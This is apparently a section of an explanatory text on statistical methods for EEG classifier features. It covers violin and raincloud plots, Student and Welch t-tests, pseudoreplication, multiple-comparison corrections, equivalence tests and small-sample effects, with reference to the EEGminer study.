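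The software repeats this calculation at closely spaced points, draws the curve along a vertical axis and adds its mirror image. The mirror image adds no information but makes changes in width easier to see. Many programs then add lines at the quartiles, the values that divide the data into four equal parts. In *Violin Plots* (Hintze and Nelson, 1998), which introduced the method, a box plot runs down the middle. Its box extends from the lower to the upper quartile, and a circle marks the median. Hintze and Nelson chose the name because one of their first graphs looked like a violin.

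The bandwidth has a large influence on the shape. A small one produces a bump for almost every value, while a large one merges separate groups into a single hill. MedCalc uses a common rule of thumb from the statistician Bernard Silverman:

h = 0.9 × min(SD, IQR/1.34) × n^(−1/5)

The interquartile range (IQR) is the distance between the lower and upper quartiles. In a normal distribution, IQR/1.34 is about equal to the standard deviation. Using the smaller of IQR/1.34 and the standard deviation prevents a few extreme values from increasing the bandwidth too much.

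For normally distributed data, this gives a bandwidth of about 0.57 standard deviations with 10 values and 0.23 with 1,000. Halving the bandwidth takes 32 times as many values. Hintze and Nelson smoothed more simply, by counting the values within an interval around each point. They recommended an interval between 10% and 40% of the range of the data, and found that about 15% often worked well.

Smoothing also makes a distribution look wider than it is. Under Silverman's rule, a violin drawn from 10 values has a standard deviation about 11% larger than that of the data, compared with about 2% for 1,000 values. A class with far fewer values than the other can therefore look more spread out even when both have the same spread.

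### Comparing two violins

The violins in EEGminer have a line at the median and one at each quartile, with half the values between the quartile lines. The t-test printed above each pair of violins compares means. When a feature is skewed, either the mean or the median can differ clearly between the two violins while the other is almost the same.

Violin plots are particularly useful when distributions have the same average but different shapes. Hintze and Nelson simulated three sets of 10,000 values, all centred on zero with the same median and interquartile range. One had peaks at −5 and 5, one was spread evenly between −10 and 10, and one was normally distributed. The boxes in their box plots were identical, but the violins had very different shapes.

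*Informative data visualization with raincloud plots in JASP* (Ott, van den Bergh and colleagues, 2025) presents four constructed samples of 111 values with the same mean (0.04) and standard deviation (0.27). A test of whether the mean exceeds zero gives p = 0.049 for every sample. One sample is roughly normal, one has two peaks, one is skewed and one contains many outliers. If these values were differences between music and rest for 111 listeners, the two peaks might mean that some listeners respond and others don't, but the test result would be the same as if everyone responded slightly.

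Groups can also overlap heavily when their means clearly differ. In another simulated example from Ott and colleagues, groups A and C have 50 people each and means of 0.51 and 0.59, about one standard deviation apart. The statistical evidence for a difference is extremely strong, but two normal distributions one standard deviation apart share 62% of their area. A randomly chosen member of group C would have a lower value than a randomly chosen member of group A 24% of the time. A classifier using only this feature, with a threshold halfway between the means, would be right 69% of the time.

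That is about as accurate as the whole EEGminer magnitude model on music and rest, so the violins for any single one of its features probably overlap even more. If a feature's means are 0.19 standard deviations apart, as in the earlier calculation with 25 features, the two distributions share 92% of their area. The two violins would look identical to most readers, but a t-test with 761 recordings in each class would usually detect the difference.

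Two violins also don't show which values belong to the same person. If the subjects' values rose from 10 to 11 and from 2 to 3 between class A and class B, the violins would be wide and overlap, even though everyone's value rose by 1. For paired data, Rousselet and colleagues recommend plotting the distribution of the differences. A single violin of music minus rest, with a line at zero, would show how many listeners had higher values during music.

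### Shapes that are not in the data

A violin from five values looks as smooth as one from 5,000. Hintze and Nelson warn that too much smoothing of a small sample "gives the illusion of knowing the shape of the distribution", and suggest at least 30 observations. *Analyzing the Fine Structure of Distributions* (Thrun, Gehlert and Ultsch, 2019) proposes an alternative, the mirrored density plot, which by default shows only individual points if there are fewer than 50 values.

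Even with large samples, violin plots can hide peaks or suggest false ones. Thrun and colleagues mixed two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, drawing 15,500 values from each, and gradually moved their means apart. In theory, such a mixture has two peaks once the means are more than 2 apart. A statistical test for more than one peak reliably detected them from a distance of about 2.5. Violin plots from the Python library seaborn showed two peaks from 2.4, but those from the R package vioplot showed only one at every distance tested. With 1,000 evenly spread values, seaborn's violin plot seemed to show several peaks that the test did not support.

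Thrun and colleagues were promoting their own plot, and they compared the programs at their default settings in 2019. Still, many researchers never change the defaults, and a reader who sees only the finished figure cannot tell how much of the shape comes from the software. Researchers can state the program and bandwidth they used, and check whether a bump remains when they halve or double the bandwidth.

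Violins can also extend to impossible values. *Visualising harms in publications of randomised controlled trials* gives an example in which violins of white blood cell counts reach below zero. EEGminer's correlation features are absolute values, so they must lie between 0 and 1. But if one recording has a correlation of 0.02 and the bandwidth is 0.05, 34% of its bell curve lies below zero.

Cutting the violin off at zero removes the impossible values but does not correct the rest of the shape. Smoothing has spread some of the density from just above zero to below it, so the violin is too narrow just above zero, possibly where the data are most concentrated. One solution is to mirror every value across zero, calculate the density of the original and mirrored values together, and then keep only the part above zero at twice its height. The same method works at 1 for very strong correlations.

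The size of a violin usually doesn't indicate how many values the class has. In the original design, all violins have the same maximum width. Hintze and Nelson noticed that this made their two-peaked sample look smaller than the normal one, although both had 10,000 values. MedCalc gives every violin the same area, whatever the number of values. In a comparison of all the EEGminer songs with the rest recordings, one violin would represent 22,830 recordings and the other 761, but a reader could not tell from their areas.

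Plotting programs can make each violin's area proportional to its number of values, but with a ratio of 30 to 1 the smaller class's violin would be very thin. Printing the numbers under the violins is clearer, with recordings and people counted separately, as in "22,830 recordings from 761 people" rather than just "n = 22,830".

### Adding the data back

Raw points make a small sample obvious and show whether a long tail is made up of many values or a single outlier. The raincloud plot described in *Raincloud plots* combines half a violin, a box plot and the individual values. The software jitters the points, moving them slightly sideways so that they don't hide each other. If each person has several recordings, it is usually better to plot one point per person.

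These plots are becoming more common, at least in psychology. Ott and colleagues looked at short articles in one leading journal whose data would have suited a raincloud plot. In 2013, 2% showed individual values and none used a raincloud plot. By 2023, 9% had raincloud plots and another 29% showed individual values in other ways, but almost half still used bar charts. Some researchers who explain classifiers also show the data. The supplement to *Interpretable task-evoked and resting-state EEG signatures* contains SHAP plots and combined box and violin plots for several of the same features, including alpha power.

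A cumulative curve needs no smoothing at all. At each value x, it shows the share of the data at or below x:

F̂(x) = (number of values ≤ x)/n

For the values 1, 2 and 4, the curve jumps to one third at 1, to two thirds at 2 and to 1 at 4. There is no bandwidth to choose, and the curve cannot show values outside the data. A small sample produces visible steps. When both classes are in one graph, the horizontal gap between their curves at half height is the difference between the medians. If the classes have the same median but one has more spread, the curves cross.

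Cumulative curves show peaks less clearly, but they can help to test for them. The dip test, which Thrun and colleagues used as their benchmark, measures the largest vertical distance between the data's cumulative curve and the closest cumulative curve of any single-peaked distribution. Montalcini and Rousseeuw (2025), in *The bixplot*, build this test into a new kind of plot. If there are at least 30 values and the test gives p < 0.01, the program divides the data into groups and draws a separate shape for each, with a line for every value.

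Montalcini and Rousseeuw tried the bixplot on the bill lengths of penguins from three islands. For Dream Island, the bixplot showed two groups that were harder to recognise in an ordinary violin plot. Each sex still showed two groups when plotted separately, so sex could not fully explain them. Researchers could likewise split a two-peaked EEG feature by age or recording session to look for the source of the peaks.

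Colouring the points can also reveal an alternative explanation for a class difference. In the simulated data from Ott and colleagues, group C had higher scores than the other groups but lower values on another variable, which might have caused the difference. For an EEG feature, that variable could be the amount of eye movement in each recording. If the class with more gamma also contained most of the recordings with strong eye movements, the researchers would need to compare recordings with similar eye movements before attributing the difference to the brain.

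## What does a two-sample test establish about a feature?

The result of a two-sample t-test depends on the difference between the class means and on the number of subjects. The test assumes that the values are independent, which is often untrue of EEG recordings.

### The Student and Welch tests

Both common versions of the test divide the difference between the class means, m₁ − m₂, by its standard error. Student's version assumes that the feature has the same spread in both classes and combines the two standard deviations, s₁ and s₂, into one:

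t = (m₁ − m₂) / (s √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

s² = ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of values in the classes. Welch's version lets the spreads differ:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Software converts t to a p-value. With hundreds of subjects, a t above 1.96 or below −1.96 gives p < 0.05, and small samples need a t farther from zero. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends Welch's test as the default. The choice of test matters most when the classes differ in both size and spread.

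Both versions also assume that the sample means roughly follow a normal distribution. With hundreds of subjects, this assumption is usually safe even if the feature is skewed, but the mean may still be a poor summary of it. For measures such as response times, Hupé (2015), in *Statistical inferences under the Null hypothesis*, suggests averaging the logarithms instead.

### A small p-value for a weak feature

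Suppose 400 women and 361 men each contribute one value of a feature, and the means differ by 0.2 standard deviations (d = 0.2). Dividing the top and bottom of Student's formula by s gives

t = d / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = 0.2 / 0.0726 = 2.76

and p is about 0.006. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, yet the feature says very little about any one person. If both distributions are normal, the probability that a random member of the higher class has a higher value than a random member of the lower class is

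ranking probability = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For d = 0.2 this is 56%, when coin flips would achieve 50%. A classifier with a threshold halfway between the means would be right 54% of the time.

The 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 0.06 to 0.34, which corresponds to ranking probabilities of 52% to 60%. Readers need d and its interval as well as the p-value, because p depends on both the size of the difference and the sample size. With about 3,100 people in each class, d = 0.05 would give p = 0.05, although the ranking probability would be only 51%.

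Hupé argues that the null hypothesis is never exactly true in brain imaging, because groups and conditions always differ in some irrelevant way, such as motivation or attention. A big enough study will therefore find a significant difference almost anywhere. The neuroscientist Karl Friston concluded that studies should not include too many subjects, and put the best number between 16 and 32. Hupé seems right to reject this on the grounds that a larger sample always gives a better estimate of the effect and causes trouble only for researchers who look only at the significance threshold. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls effect sizes "the most important outcome of empirical studies".

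### Thirty songs from each person

If each of the 761 people supplies 30 songs, there are 22,830 values. With group sizes of 12,000 and 10,830 and the same d of 0.2, the formula gives a t of about 15. But one person's recordings resemble one another, so this t is too large.

The within-subject correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is the share of the feature's variance, within a class, that comes from lasting differences between people. With m recordings per person, the variance of a class mean is larger than it would be for independent recordings by a factor called the design effect:

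design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 30 songs and ρ = 0.5, this is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5. The standard error is too small by a factor of √15.5 = 3.9, so the correct t is 15.1/3.9 = 3.8.

| Data, with d = 0.2 throughout | t |
|---|---|
| One song per person | 2.8 |
| 30 songs per person, treated as independent | 15.1 |
| 30 songs per person, ρ = 0.1 | 7.6 |
| 30 songs per person, ρ = 0.5 | 3.8 |

The extra songs help by averaging out some of the noise within each person. But with ρ = 0.5, the 22,830 songs carry only as much information about the class means as 1,473 independent recordings, and even an unlimited number of songs could not raise t above 3.9 without more people.

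Treating the songs as independent also produces false positives. If women and men did not differ, a test at the 5% level would give a significant result 62% of the time with ρ = 0.5 and 32% with ρ = 0.1. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing*, call this error "inflating the units of analysis". For a claim about groups of people, they count subjects, not the observations within each subject.

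The simplest remedy is to average each person's recordings and run the t-test on the 761 means. In the example with ρ = 0.5, this gives the same t of 3.8. The alternative is a mixed model, which keeps every recording but includes a term for the person:

xₛᵢ = a + b × classₛ + uₛ + eₛᵢ

Here xₛᵢ is the value in recording i of subject s, b is the class difference, uₛ is that subject's deviation from the class average, and eₛᵢ is the remaining noise.

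Makin and Orban de Xivry say a mixed model is perhaps the best solution, but easy to misuse. McNabb and Murayama (2021), in *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience*, defend averaging each subject's recordings instead. They simulated 12 subjects with ten recordings each, six subjects per condition, and both methods gave t = 2.68 and p = 0.023. The methods are mathematically equivalent when every subject has the same number of recordings, and their results remain close when the numbers vary moderately.

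Aarts and colleagues suggested that averaging could reduce a test's power, its probability of detecting a real difference, by 40%. McNabb and Murayama attribute this figure to a version of the mixed model that produces too many false positives when there are few subjects. They add that the percentage is relative, so a fall in power from 8% to 7% would count as a loss of 12.5%. Mixed models can also fail to estimate the variation between subjects properly, which happened in more than 20% of McNabb and Murayama's small simulated samples with ρ = 0.1. For a feature with one value per song and 30 songs per person, averaging is easier and loses nothing.

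Researchers can also calculate an effect for each person and then test those effects across people. Wenzel, Golenia and Blankertz (2016) did this in *Classification of Eye Fixation Related Potentials for Variable Stimulus Saliency*, with 16 people who searched a screen for targets. Each person supplied roughly 1,700 usable EEG segments per condition. For each person, they calculated the correlation between the signal and the label (target or distractor) at every electrode and time point. They then tested whether the average correlation across the 16 people differed from zero.

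The EEGminer study's comparison of women and men probably overstates the number of independent units. Ludwig and colleagues state that this task used all recordings and that the violin plots cover all samples, but they don't mention averaging by person. If the t-tests treated every song as independent and ρ was 0.5, each t was too large by a factor of 3.9. A t of 5, with a p-value below one in a million, would shrink to 1.3, with p = 0.2. Some or all of the seven differences may well survive this correction, but the strong t-test results alone cannot establish that.

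### Two recordings from the same person

The comparison of music and rest has the opposite problem. Each person supplied one recording of each kind, so a paired t-test is possible: it takes the difference within each person and tests whether the mean of these differences is zero. If the feature has the same standard deviation σ in both conditions, and r is the correlation between people's two values, the variance of the differences is

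σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r)

The independent test leaves out the last term and uses 2σ². The mean difference is the same in both tests, so

paired t = independent t / √(1 − r)

Suppose music raises a feature by 0.08 standard deviations in 761 people. The independent test gives t = 1.56 and p = 0.12. The paired test gives t = 2.21 and p = 0.03 if the correlation r between each person's two measurements is 0.5, and t = 3.49 and p = 0.0005 if r is 0.8. An independent test can therefore miss a real difference that a paired test would detect in the same recordings.

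In the EEGminer study, each person's two recordings share the same skull, headset and session, so their correlation r was probably positive and the independent test's t-values for music and rest were probably too small. The study does not report r, so this is an inference from the stated design. If it is right, the tests partly explain why some results for music were weak while those for women and men were uniformly strong. Comparing the two sets of results would require a paired test for music and rest, and one value per person for women and men.

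Pairing doesn't make the feature more useful to a classifier that receives one recording from a stranger and has no resting value to subtract. Suppose d = 0.2 and r = 0.9. The feature would be higher in a random music recording than in a random rest recording from someone else 56% of the time, but 67% of people would have a higher value during music than during their own rest. Lakens suggests that when a research question is inherently about changes within individuals, an effect size that includes the correlation summarises the result best. How music affects the brain is such a question, but the ordinary d is more relevant for judging how much a single feature could have helped EEGminer.

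### Testing many features

At the 5% level, seven independent tests of features with no class difference have a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive. The support vector machine in the EEGminer study used 84 magnitude features. If none of them differed between classes, 84 independent tests would produce about four false positives on average, with a 99% chance of at least one.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. A level of 0.05 becomes 0.05/7 = 0.0071 for seven features and 0.05/84 = 0.0006 for 84. The feature with d = 0.2 and p = 0.006 is therefore significant if seven features are tested, but with 84 it would need a d of about 0.25 to be significant.

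Researchers therefore have to decide which tests to count together when correcting for multiple comparisons. Hupé points out that two researchers with identical data can reach opposite conclusions because one of them planned more tests, and that counting every possible test would be just as absurd. He offers no general solution. For EEGminer's top correlation features, dividing the significance threshold by seven is too lenient if the model first selected them from thousands of candidates in the same recordings.

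The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive. Researchers who can tolerate a few may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives among the significant results. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with 0.05 × i/m. It then finds the last p-value within its limit and accepts that result and all those above it. Here is an invented example with seven features:

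| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.050 | 0.007 |

The fifth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure accepts the first five features, even though the third feature's p-value exceeds its own limit. The Bonferroni correction accepts two features.

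Groppe, Urbach and Kutas (2011), in *Mass univariate analysis of event-related brain potentials/fields I*, note that the procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for certain kinds of positive dependence. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version works for any dependence, but for m tests it divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.6 for seven features and 5 for 84.

Permutation tests can account directly for the dependence between features. For paired data, the computer swaps the two condition labels within randomly chosen people, recalculates every t-value and records the most extreme one. Thousands of repetitions show how large the most extreme t tends to be by chance. Because each person's features stay together during a swap, strongly correlated features count as fewer separate tests.

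Groppe and colleagues applied several corrections for multiple comparisons to one experiment with eight participants and 5,226 combinations of electrode and time. Without correction, the threshold for significance was a t of 2.36. It rose to 3.00 with Benjamini–Hochberg, 5.65 with Benjamini–Yekutieli and 8.73 with the permutation test.

Cluster permutation tests make use of the fact that real effects usually extend over neighbouring electrodes and frequencies. Researchers could apply one to the curves for music and rest, which Ludwig and colleagues judged by eye:

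1. Calculate a paired t-value at each electrode and frequency.
2. Discard those below a threshold, such as the value for an uncorrected p of 0.05.
3. Join the remaining neighbours into clusters and add up the t-values in each.
4. Swap the labels "music" and "rest" within randomly chosen people, repeat the first three steps and record the largest sum.
5. After thousands of repetitions, take as a cluster's p-value the share of these sums that are at least as large as its own.

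A cluster-based test is good at detecting broad effects, but a significant cluster only shows that there is an effect somewhere in the data. In the experiment that Groppe and colleagues analysed, one cluster ran from 208 to 752 milliseconds and merged two brain responses that researchers normally treat as distinct. The test also missed a narrower effect with t-values below −8. At P7, where EEGminer's theta feature appeared as alpha in the grand averages, a single cluster covering both bands would not show which band had changed.

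### Tests that respond to more than the mean

The Mann–Whitney test replaces the values with their ranks, so a few extreme recordings have little influence. It compares every value in one class with every value in the other and counts how often the first is larger, with ties counting as half. Dividing this count by the number of pairs estimates the ranking probability without assuming that the values are normally distributed.

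However, ranks do not always reveal a difference in spread. In the earlier example with alpha values of 9, 10 and 11 at rest and 5, 10 and 15 during music, the music value wins 4.5 of the nine comparisons, exactly half. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is sensitive to any difference between two distributions. Its statistic is the largest vertical gap between the classes' cumulative curves:

D = max |F̂₁(x) − F̂₂(x)|

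In the example, D is 1/3. Three values per class are far too few for significance, but with enough data the test would detect the difference.

*KnowEEG* (Sahota, Foumani and colleagues, 2025) uses both tests for different purposes. Its program calculates 783 statistics for each electrode, or 10,962 for a headset with 14 electrodes, as well as measures of connectivity. In the October 2026 version, it then filters the electrode statistics with a Mann–Whitney test and the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. The filter uses only the training data, so the subjects in the test set don't influence which features remain. The program then trains a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on the features that pass.

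Here the tests come before the model, whereas EEGminer's came after it. A false positive does little harm, since the forest need not use a useless feature. A false negative is more serious because it permanently removes a useful feature. Sahota and colleagues acknowledge that testing features one at a time can discard those that are useful only in combination, like the two coin flips whose disagreement determined the label.

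On recordings with eyes open or closed, the program was 92.8% accurate. Its most important electrode statistic was permutation entropy at O1, a measure of how irregular the order of successive values is. The standard deviation of this feature was 0.16 with eyes open and 0.47 with eyes closed, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave p < 0.0001. If both distributions were normal with the same mean, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D would be 0.24, and a classifier using only the distance from that mean could be right 74% of the time, but a t-test would not detect the difference. The actual distributions were probably also shifted relative to each other, because otherwise the feature would have been unlikely to pass the Mann–Whitney filter.

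The p-value is less convincing than the difference in spread. The dataset contains 12,296 two-second samples from only 60 people, about 205 each. If the test treated the samples as independent, it had the same problem as a test on 22,830 songs.

A permutation test can use any statistic, including the difference in medians or standard deviations. Groppe and colleagues give an invented example in which three people have differences of 1.8, 0.9 and 2.0 microvolts between two conditions, so t = 4.63. Swapping the condition labels for one person flips the sign of that person's difference, so there are eight possible patterns of signs. Only the original pattern and its mirror image give a t as extreme as 4.63, so the two-sided p-value is 2/8 = 0.25. Groppe and colleagues give 1/8, which counts only one direction. With three people, no result could be significant, however large the differences.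 For larger samples, the computer draws patterns at random, and they cite a rule of thumb of at least 1,000 patterns for a 5% level and 5,000 for a 1% level.

When the classes contain different people, a permutation test randomly reassigns the labels "female" and "male" among them. It must give all of a person's recordings the same label, or it will treat the recordings as independent. The null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical, so a small p-value may reflect a difference in spread even if the researchers chose the difference in means as their statistic.

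### When a test finds no difference

A result of p = 0.3 can mean that the classes barely differ or that the study was too small to tell. It also doesn't show that the feature differs less between the classes than another feature with p = 0.01. Makin and Orban de Xivry illustrate this with two groups of 20 people in which a correlation is almost the same but significant in only one group.

The EEGminer study claims that music affects connectivity differently in the left and right temporal areas, but its t-tests examined each connection separately. Even a clear result on the left and a weak one on the right would not establish a difference between the sides. To test for one, researchers would calculate how much a connection on the left and its mirror image on the right changed in each listener, then compare the two changes in a paired test.

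No test can prove that a difference is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can support the claim that it is too small to matter. Researchers first choose a lower and an upper bound, Δ_L and Δ_U, for differences they consider negligible. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), then calculates

t_L = (m₁ − m₂ − Δ_L) / SE

t_U = (m₁ − m₂ − Δ_U) / SE

where SE is the standard error of the difference. A large positive t_L is evidence that the true difference lies above the lower bound, and a large negative t_U that it lies below the upper one. If both one-sided p-values are below 0.05, the researchers conclude that the difference is negligible. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval has to lie entirely between the bounds.

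Suppose the bounds are d = ±0.2 and the observed difference is 0.03. With 400 women and 361 men, the 90% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.15, so the classes are equivalent by this standard. With 20 people in each class, it runs from −0.50 to 0.56, so the result is inconclusive. An ordinary t-test would be non-significant in both cases. Tomek and colleagues point out that a difference can also be significant and negligible. If the bounds were ±0.4, the feature with d = 0.2 and p = 0.006 would be an example, because its 90% interval is 0.08 to 0.32.

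The result of an equivalence test depends heavily on its bounds. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends deriving them in advance from the smallest effect of interest. In pain research, for example, *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a bound of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, the change at which patients with back pain report feeling slightly better. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* instead derives the bounds from the number of trials and the desired error rates. For a 5% error rate and 80% power, 30 trials would give bounds of about d = ±0.76, and 100 trials about ±0.41. This gives the test a reasonable chance of succeeding, but it also means that smaller experiments count larger effects as negligible.

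Even equivalence bounds of d = ±0.2 are too wide for a feature in a classifier. All 25 features in the earlier calculation could pass an equivalence test as negligible, although together they gave a UAR of 0.68. With bounds of ±0.1, 28 independent features just inside the limit could still give a UAR of 0.60 together. Establishing equivalence within ±0.1 would take about 540 women and 540 men with one value each, even if the observed difference were zero. The 761 pairs of music and rest recordings could be enough if r was 0.5 and the observed difference was below 0.04.

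## What goes wrong when samples are small or classes are unequal in size?

A study with 20 people in each class will usually miss a class difference of moderate size. If it does find one, its estimate of the difference will be too large. Unequal class sizes can distort both the statistical test and the model's attributions.

### Small samples exaggerate what they find

Researchers conventionally call d = 0.5 a medium effect. The table shows how Student's t-test performs at the 5% level when the true difference is this size, assuming normal distributions. The last column averages the significant results in the right direction.

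| People in each class | Power | Smallest significant d | Average significant d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 34% | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 48% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 80% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 94% | 0.28 | 0.52 |

With 20 people per class, the observed difference has to reach 0.64 to be significant. Every significant result in the right direction therefore overestimates the true value of 0.5, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

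The winner's curse is worse for weak features, such as the hypothetical ones with d = 0.19 that together could explain EEGminer's accuracy on music and rest. With 20 people per class, the power is 9%. A significant result would overstate the size of the effect more than threefold, and about 6% of significant results would point in the wrong direction. Reaching 80% power would take about 435 people per class.

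*The impact of sample size on the reproducibility of voxel-based lesion-deficit mappings* shows the same problem in real data on brain damage and the impairments that follow it. The researchers repeatedly drew samples of various sizes from one dataset and calculated R², the share of the variation in impairment explained by the damage. About 37% of the samples of 30 people gave a significant result, and the average R² among those was 0.26. In samples of 90 or more, the average among significant results was between 0.11 and 0.13. Individual samples of 30 gave R² values from 0.00 to 0.79.

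*The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* points out that correcting for multiple tests makes the exaggeration worse, because only the largest estimates pass the stricter threshold. With 20 people per class and a Bonferroni correction for seven features, d has to reach about 0.90 to be significant. The correction still reduces false positives, but researchers shouldn't treat the significant effect sizes as good estimates.

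*Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* describes it as a fallacy to conclude that an effect must be strong because even a small study detected it, since noise can also push a result over the threshold. Makin and Orban de Xivry simulated pairs of unrelated variables and found that false positives had correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 observations, but only 0.2 to 0.25 with 100.

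Measurement noise has the opposite effect and shrinks the standardized difference. If half of a feature's variance within each class is noise and the rest reflects stable differences between people, a true d of 0.5 falls to 0.5 × √0.5 = 0.35. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* warns that published results can suffer from both biases. There is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Collecting more trials per person can help, but it doesn't replace recruiting more people. ERP Info's *How Many Trials Should You Include in Your ERP Experiment?* summarises a study by Boudewyn and colleagues, in which doubling the recommended number of trials often more than doubled power. The gain was larger for comparisons within people than for comparisons between groups, where lasting differences between people remain however many trials each person completes.

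### The lowest possible p-value

The earlier permutation test on three people could not give a significant result, and tests that compare two separate classes have a similar limit. There are only 20 ways to divide six people into two classes of three. Even if the classes don't overlap, the actual division and its mirror image are equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/20 = 0.1. The minimum is 2/70 = 0.029 with four people in each class and 2/252 = 0.008 with five.

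Correcting for multiple tests can make significance impossible again. *LigHTS*, a study of laboratory gels with as few as three or four per condition, notes that correcting for just two comparisons can raise the minimum p-value of 0.029 above 0.05. The researchers therefore reported confidence intervals for the individual comparisons and relied on tests for a trend across all conditions. With a Bonferroni correction for the 84 magnitude features in the EEGminer study's support vector machine, each class would need at least seven people before any feature could be significant.

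Paired designs have fewer possible arrangements for the same number of measurements. *EEG Evidence Reveals Zolpidem-Related Alterations and Prognostic Value in Disorders of Consciousness* compared the EEG of subgroups of four patients at two points in time, which allows only 2⁴ = 16 patterns of signs. The paper added one to the numerator and denominator to avoid p-values of zero, and gave the lowest possible p-value as 1/17 = 0.059. A two-sided test also counts the pattern with every sign reversed, so its minimum would be 2/16 = 0.125 even without this adjustment. Neither test could have found a difference significant at the 0.05 level. A two-sided test needs at least six people to get below 0.05, with a minimum of 2/64 = 0.031.

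The Mann–Whitney test has the same limitation. According to *How many biological replicates are needed in an RNA-seq experiment*, it gives the same p-value whenever every value in one class exceeds every value in the other, however large or small the gap.

A t-test has no such minimum, because it assumes a normal distribution. De Winter (2013), in *Using the Student’s t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, simulated 100,000 comparisons for each of several sample sizes and differences. With normal data and equal spreads, Student's test gave these results:

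| Values in each class | False positives | Power at d = 1 | Power at d = 2 | Power at d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9% | 10% | 22% | 56% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 16% | 46% | 95% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 29% | 79% | over 99% |

The false positive rate was 3.4% with three values per class from a strongly skewed distribution. Converting the values to ranks before the t-test was less reliable. It gave 9.9% false positives with three normally distributed values per class, and could never reach significance with two per class.

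De Winter concludes that there is no objection in principle to a t-test with two values per class. This is right about false positives under these conditions, but such tests detect only huge differences. A classifier using a single feature with d = 2 would be right 84% of the time, far better than the whole EEGminer model on music and rest.

### Why attributions change from fold to fold

A model trained on few people has uncertain weights for the same reason that a small sample has an uncertain mean. Correlated features add to the uncertainty. If alpha at O1 and alpha at O2 nearly always rise and fall together, the data determine their combined contribution well but each one's share of it poorly.

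Consider a linear model fitted by least squares to two standardised features with a correlation r. If σ² is the variance of the errors that remain and n is the number of people, then

variance of (w₁ − w₂) ≈ 2σ² / (n(1 − r))

Suppose two features have a correlation r of 0.9, their best possible weights are 0.3 and 0.1, and the labels are +1 and −1. A model trained on 40 people would rank the two features in the wrong order about 38% of the time, compared with 6% for a model trained on 1,000 people. Both models might predict almost equally well, because swapping one feature for its near-copy barely changes the output.

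An L1 penalty like EEGminer's can make the changes more abrupt. It tends to drop redundant features, so changing a few people in the training data can remove such a feature from the list altogether.

Agreement between folds can also be misleading. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their people, so a feature that is important in all ten folds may not be important in a new sample.

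*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an experiment with artificial data in which ten features formed two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group. The researchers trained 30 models and compared how they ranked each pair of features from the same group. Seven of the 20 pairs had an unstable order even when the classes were equal in size. For the least stable pair, 11 models ranked the features one way and 19 the other, so two models chosen at random would disagree 48% of the time.

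When one class was three times as large as the other, 19 of the 20 pairs were unstable, and at five to one all of them were. The models now split 15 to 15 on the least stable pair, the maximum possible disagreement. According to the paper, a small minority class constrains the model less, so many different weightings of the features do almost equally well.

### Unequal classes in a t-test

The precision of a comparison depends mostly on the smaller class. If both classes have the same spread, the equivalent size of two equal classes is the harmonic mean:

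equivalent size per class = 2n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

For 900 people in one class and 100 in the other, this is 180,000/1,000 = 180 per class, so the 1,000 people give the same precision as 360 people divided equally. Even with an unlimited number of people in the larger class, the precision would only match that of 200 people in each class.

Unequal sizes alone do not invalidate Student's t-test, but they make it very sensitive to unequal spreads. Suppose two classes have the same mean, but one has 100 values with a standard deviation of 1 and the other has 10 values with a standard deviation of 3. Student's t-test pools their variances into (99 × 1 + 9 × 9)/108 = 1.67, which gives a standard error of 0.43. The correct value is √(1/100 + 9/10) = 0.95.

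| Larger class (100 values) | Smaller class (10 values) | Student's standard error | Correct standard error | Student's false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1 | SD 3 | 0.43 | 0.95 | about 38% |
| SD 3 | SD 1 | 0.96 | 0.44 | below 0.01% |

Student's t-test uses a combined standard deviation that comes mostly from the larger class, even though the smaller class contributes most of the uncertainty about the difference in means. When the smaller class is more variable, the test underestimates that uncertainty and often rejects a true null hypothesis. When the larger class is more variable, the test overestimates the uncertainty, so it almost never rejects a true null hypothesis but misses real differences unless they exceed about four correctly calculated standard errors.

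Welch's test keeps false positives close to 5% in both cases, but it can't make up for having so little data in the small class. In the first case, it has only about nine degrees of freedom, roughly as if the small class's ten variable values were the whole study, and the means would have to differ by about 2.2 to be significant.

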